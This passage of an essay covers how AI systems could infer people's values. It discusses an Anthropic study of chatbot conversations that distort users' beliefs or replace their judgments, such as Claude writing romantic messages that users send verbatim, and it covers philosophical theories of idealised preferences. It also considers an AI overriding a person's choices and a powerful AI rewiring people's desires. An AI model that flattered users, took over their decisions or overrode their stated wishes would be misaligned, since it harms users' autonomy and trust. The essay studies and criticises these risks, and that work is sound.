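| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Claude writes messages that the user sends to a romantic interest word for word |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software.

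To see how users felt about such conversations, the team examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgments or actions. The share was below average when the transcript suggested that users had made judgments or acted in ways that didn't fit their values, as when some sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".

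This is weaker evidence of approval followed by regret than it seems. The team often identified the second group by its expressions of regret, and someone who has just complained about Claude's advice is unlikely to click the thumbs-up. The lower ratings therefore partly reflect how the team found the cases. Unlike the shopping experiment with delayed ratings, the study didn't compare the same person's ratings before and after they acted. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

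Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average. Asking for their judgment later wouldn't help in these cases, because they hadn't discovered the mistake.

A high rating for a potentially disempowering conversation isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who hates writing messages may be happy to have Claude write them, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting desire to defer to Claude.

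The team also tested whether one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, encouraged disempowering replies. They wrote 360 requests meant to elicit such replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more answers hardly changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. Unlike users' clicks, the reward model therefore didn't favour disempowering answers, but it didn't discourage them either. The requests were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes judged apparently similar answers differently.

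### Wanting to want something

The woman who likes flattery but wishes she didn't has what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he described two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him to act, while the other is glad of his and would try to renew it if it faded. Watching them take the drug might not reveal this difference, but asking them could reveal it immediately.

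Frankfurt also pointed out that people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug to understand his patients, but not want to take it. Asking people which desires they want to act on is therefore a better way to learn which ones they endorse than asking which ones they would like to feel.

People can also be wrong about which desires to act on, so the desires a person wants to act on are not always her values. Suppose a man grows up in a community that condemns homosexuality. He is attracted to men and sincerely wishes he weren't. Later he moves away, gets to know some happy gay couples, and decides there was never anything wrong with him. After reflecting, he is still attracted to men but no longer wishes he weren't.

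The philosopher Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't clear why it should have special authority over the others. If it needs a third-order desire to support it, that desire would seem to need a fourth-order one. A person's wish to be rid of a desire is still evidence of what she values, but she may have picked up that wish from people whose approval she needed.

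### Inferring values from choices

An AI system that sees only a person's choices has to guess which desires matter to that person. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models guess. Following Frankfurt, it distinguishes deep values, which people want to want, such as justice, from shallow preferences, such as liking a chatbot to use first names.

One example is a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take the time to explain her options. By coincidence, all of them practise family medicine. An AI assistant that noticed only that they practise family medicine might steer her away from a specialist who explains things well.

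In the experiment, a model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user in which a value and a surface feature always went together. For example, the user might always pick an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the surface features were swapped, such as between an agent that avoids harm but writes informally and one that is fair but writes formally.

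Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the value in 30% of about 105,000 predictions, and every model scored below the 50% that guessing would give. Showing the models more of the user's choices made almost no difference. This is unsurprising, because the value and the feature always go together in those choices, so 40 examples can't separate them any better than 5 can.

For the same reason, the 30% figure doesn't measure accuracy. The examples support both predictions equally, and a real user might care more about the writing style. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable. A more worrying result is that the models followed the value only 33% of the time even when the team explicitly told them to. Telling them to reason step by step, without that instruction, lowered the rate to 25%.

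The models did much better in another test, where the team told them which values were involved. They apparently had trouble identifying a value from a series of choices, but could use it once it was named. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A short verbal report could remove the ambiguity. If the patient says she likes doctors who explain things, the assistant doesn't have to infer this from her appointments. In the lottery experiment, people's choices predicted further choices of the same kind a little better than their written instructions did. But a person's words may be more useful when the next choice separates features that had always appeared together.

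### What people would want if they knew more

People sometimes want things only because they lack information or have never had better options. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people may adapt their preferences to their circumstances. A woman whose family never let her study might sincerely say that she has no interest in studying. An AI system that took this as her final view would help keep her in the same circumstances.

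Ideal-preference theories are meant to solve this problem by basing value on what a person would want if she were better informed and thinking clearly. Muehlhauser and Helm, who doubted that people know their own desires, recommended these theories as a promising basis for an AI's goals. They feared that a very powerful AI told to satisfy people's desires as fully as possible might change the desires because that would be easiest, for example by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

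The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed one such theory in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). On his view, a desire is rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly calling to mind all the relevant information. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him when he was four might lose his aversion by thinking carefully about how rarely dogs bite. But some desires would persist no matter how much information the person considered. A heavy drinker may know exactly what alcohol does to him and still crave it.

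Peter Railton's account, in *Moral Realism* (1986), avoids this difficulty by asking what a fully informed version of someone would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, a fully informed drinker might still feel the craving but want the actual drinker to be free of it.

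The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The last condition gives weight to people's desires about their own desires. The AI would act where the predicted wishes of different people agreed, and hold back where they conflicted or where it couldn't predict them.

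Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. If the diamond is in box B, giving him box A would fulfill his request without giving him what he wants. This is an easy case because he would agree that he wanted box B as soon as he looked in the boxes. Predicting what he would want after a thousand years of learning is much harder, and he might not recognize the result as his own wish.

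There might be no single right prediction. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no one person could fully appreciate all the lives she might lead. Part of living in a closed religious community, for example, may be never having known anything else, and someone who had lived as a travelling musician couldn't experience the community that way. She could try each life in turn and forget it before the next, but she would have to remember them all to compare them. Her verdict might then depend on the order she lived them in or on how the memories came back. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that absorbing so much information might change someone so much that her wishes would no longer count as those of the original person.

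The evidence on constructed preferences gives this objection some support, since the order in which people learn the facts could affect the preference they form. The problem is less serious for small corrections. Lonnie would presumably want water whatever order he learned the facts in. But someone choosing between a career in medicine and one in music could reach different answers depending on the order, with nothing to show which is right.

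These theories must also start from the person as she is now. Brandt's test exposes a person's existing desires to the facts, and Railton's informed Lonnie still has Lonnie's body and concerns. Yudkowsky's AI would extrapolate from people as they are. To predict that the woman would apologize to her sister if she knew about the lost job, an AI must have some evidence that she cares about her sister. That evidence can come only from what she has said and done, from brain data the AI would still have to interpret, or from assumptions about people in general.

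If the starting evidence is wrong, the prediction may be wrong too. For example, the woman may have spoken warmly of her sister only because their mother was listening. The most direct way to check is to tell the woman about the job and ask her again, which produces another verbal report.

### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role rather than aim at people's preferences, much as a good accountant serves her clients but won't falsify their tax returns. They also find it unclear how anyone would put an ideal like Yudkowsky's into practice.

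The relevant standard for a general-purpose chatbot is a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such an assistant would keep in mind that it may not know what a user wants. It would help them make a difficult choice without pretending to know the answer, sometimes put their values ahead of their immediate request, and refuse to help them harm others. If the woman asked it about the argument, it might point out that it had heard only one side and ask what she wanted from the relationship.

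Their view also changes what annotators' marks mean. An annotator who marks a reply as more helpful is judging how well it meets a standard, not saying that she wants it for herself. A dog show judge can likewise pick the best poodle without wanting to own it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe such marks as data from which a model can learn the standard.

Asking people what they would enjoy and asking them what a model should do can get different answers. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Their answer is good evidence of what they would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether a model should generate these stories, since the copyright holders have a claim too.

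Someone still has to ask people what the standards are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this, because they want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. But people's answers about standards can fail in the same ways as other reports. Someone may firmly believe that an assistant shouldn't lie, yet have no opinion about how blunt it should be until she answers a survey question about it. Different groups may also have different standards. In Li's example, nurses may emphasize care of the whole patient, while doctors focus on diagnosis and treatment.

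Standards also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods use preferences recorded at one time, which don't update as users and the world change. A list of people's standards would go out of date in the same way unless developers kept asking about them.

Asking what someone in a role should do still has some advantages. A woman might not know whether she would want to hear that her illness is incurable, but be quite sure that doctors should find out what patients want to know before telling them. She can report that standard without predicting her own feelings.

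### Taking people at their word

Even if a stable and sincere report can differ from a person's values, an AI system has a reason not to ignore it in favor of a guess that seems better, because people usually know more about their own lives than anyone else does. John Stuart Mill made this argument in *On Liberty* (1859), and in Morris and colleagues' experiments, people knew more about what had driven their choices than observers who saw the same choices.

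This reason would weaken if AI systems became better than people at predicting what those people would endorse on reflection. Suppose a woman's statements about yes-or-no decisions match her values 80% of the time, an AI's guesses match them 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right in 0.85 × 0.2 = 17% of cases, and only she is right in 0.15 × 0.8 = 12%. If the AI overrode her whenever they disagreed, it would be wrong in 12 of every 29 overrides, or about 41%.

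The AI would still be right more often than she is, so accuracy alone doesn't justify following her word. But she has a right to make decisions about her own life, including bad ones. If an AI system stops her from marrying a man because it predicts she will regret it, it has made a decision that was hers to make, even if the prediction is correct. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that an AI risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, however good its intentions.

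In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that once rulers claim to know what people's "real" selves want, they can ignore what people say and coerce them in the name of those people's own freedom. Ideal-preference theories could give an AI developer the same excuse, and nobody could easily prove the developer wrong, because the ideal person doesn't exist and can't object. The developer's mistakes could also affect many people. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when it withdrew the flattering update.

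A chatbot can respect what people say they want and still raise concerns. If the woman asks it to write an angry message to her sister, it can tell her that the message may end the relationship and ask if she is sure. She can then reconsider, and the decision stays with her. The argument for following her stated wishes is weaker when she wants to harm someone else, or when she is in a crisis and may hurt herself. Sharma and colleagues put immediate safety first in such a crisis.

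It is harder to know what respect requires when people ask an AI system to decide for them. Anthropic notes that the users in its study asked what to do and usually accepted the answer, rather than being passively manipulated. Refusing to answer would override what they said they wanted, but giving a verdict might replace their values with the model's. A chatbot could offer an opinion, explain which considerations it depends on, and ask the person whether those considerations matter to them.

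People can also disagree with themselves. A smoker might tell her assistant on Sunday not to order cigarettes even if she asks for them, and then ask for them on Tuesday. Her instruction on Sunday expresses a wish about which of her desires she acts on, so it is probably closer to her values. But she might have reconsidered since then and decided that she enjoys smoking enough to accept the risk. The assistant could remind her of her instruction and ask whether she has changed her mind. She could help by saying on Sunday how long it should wait before ordering cigarettes if she asks for them.
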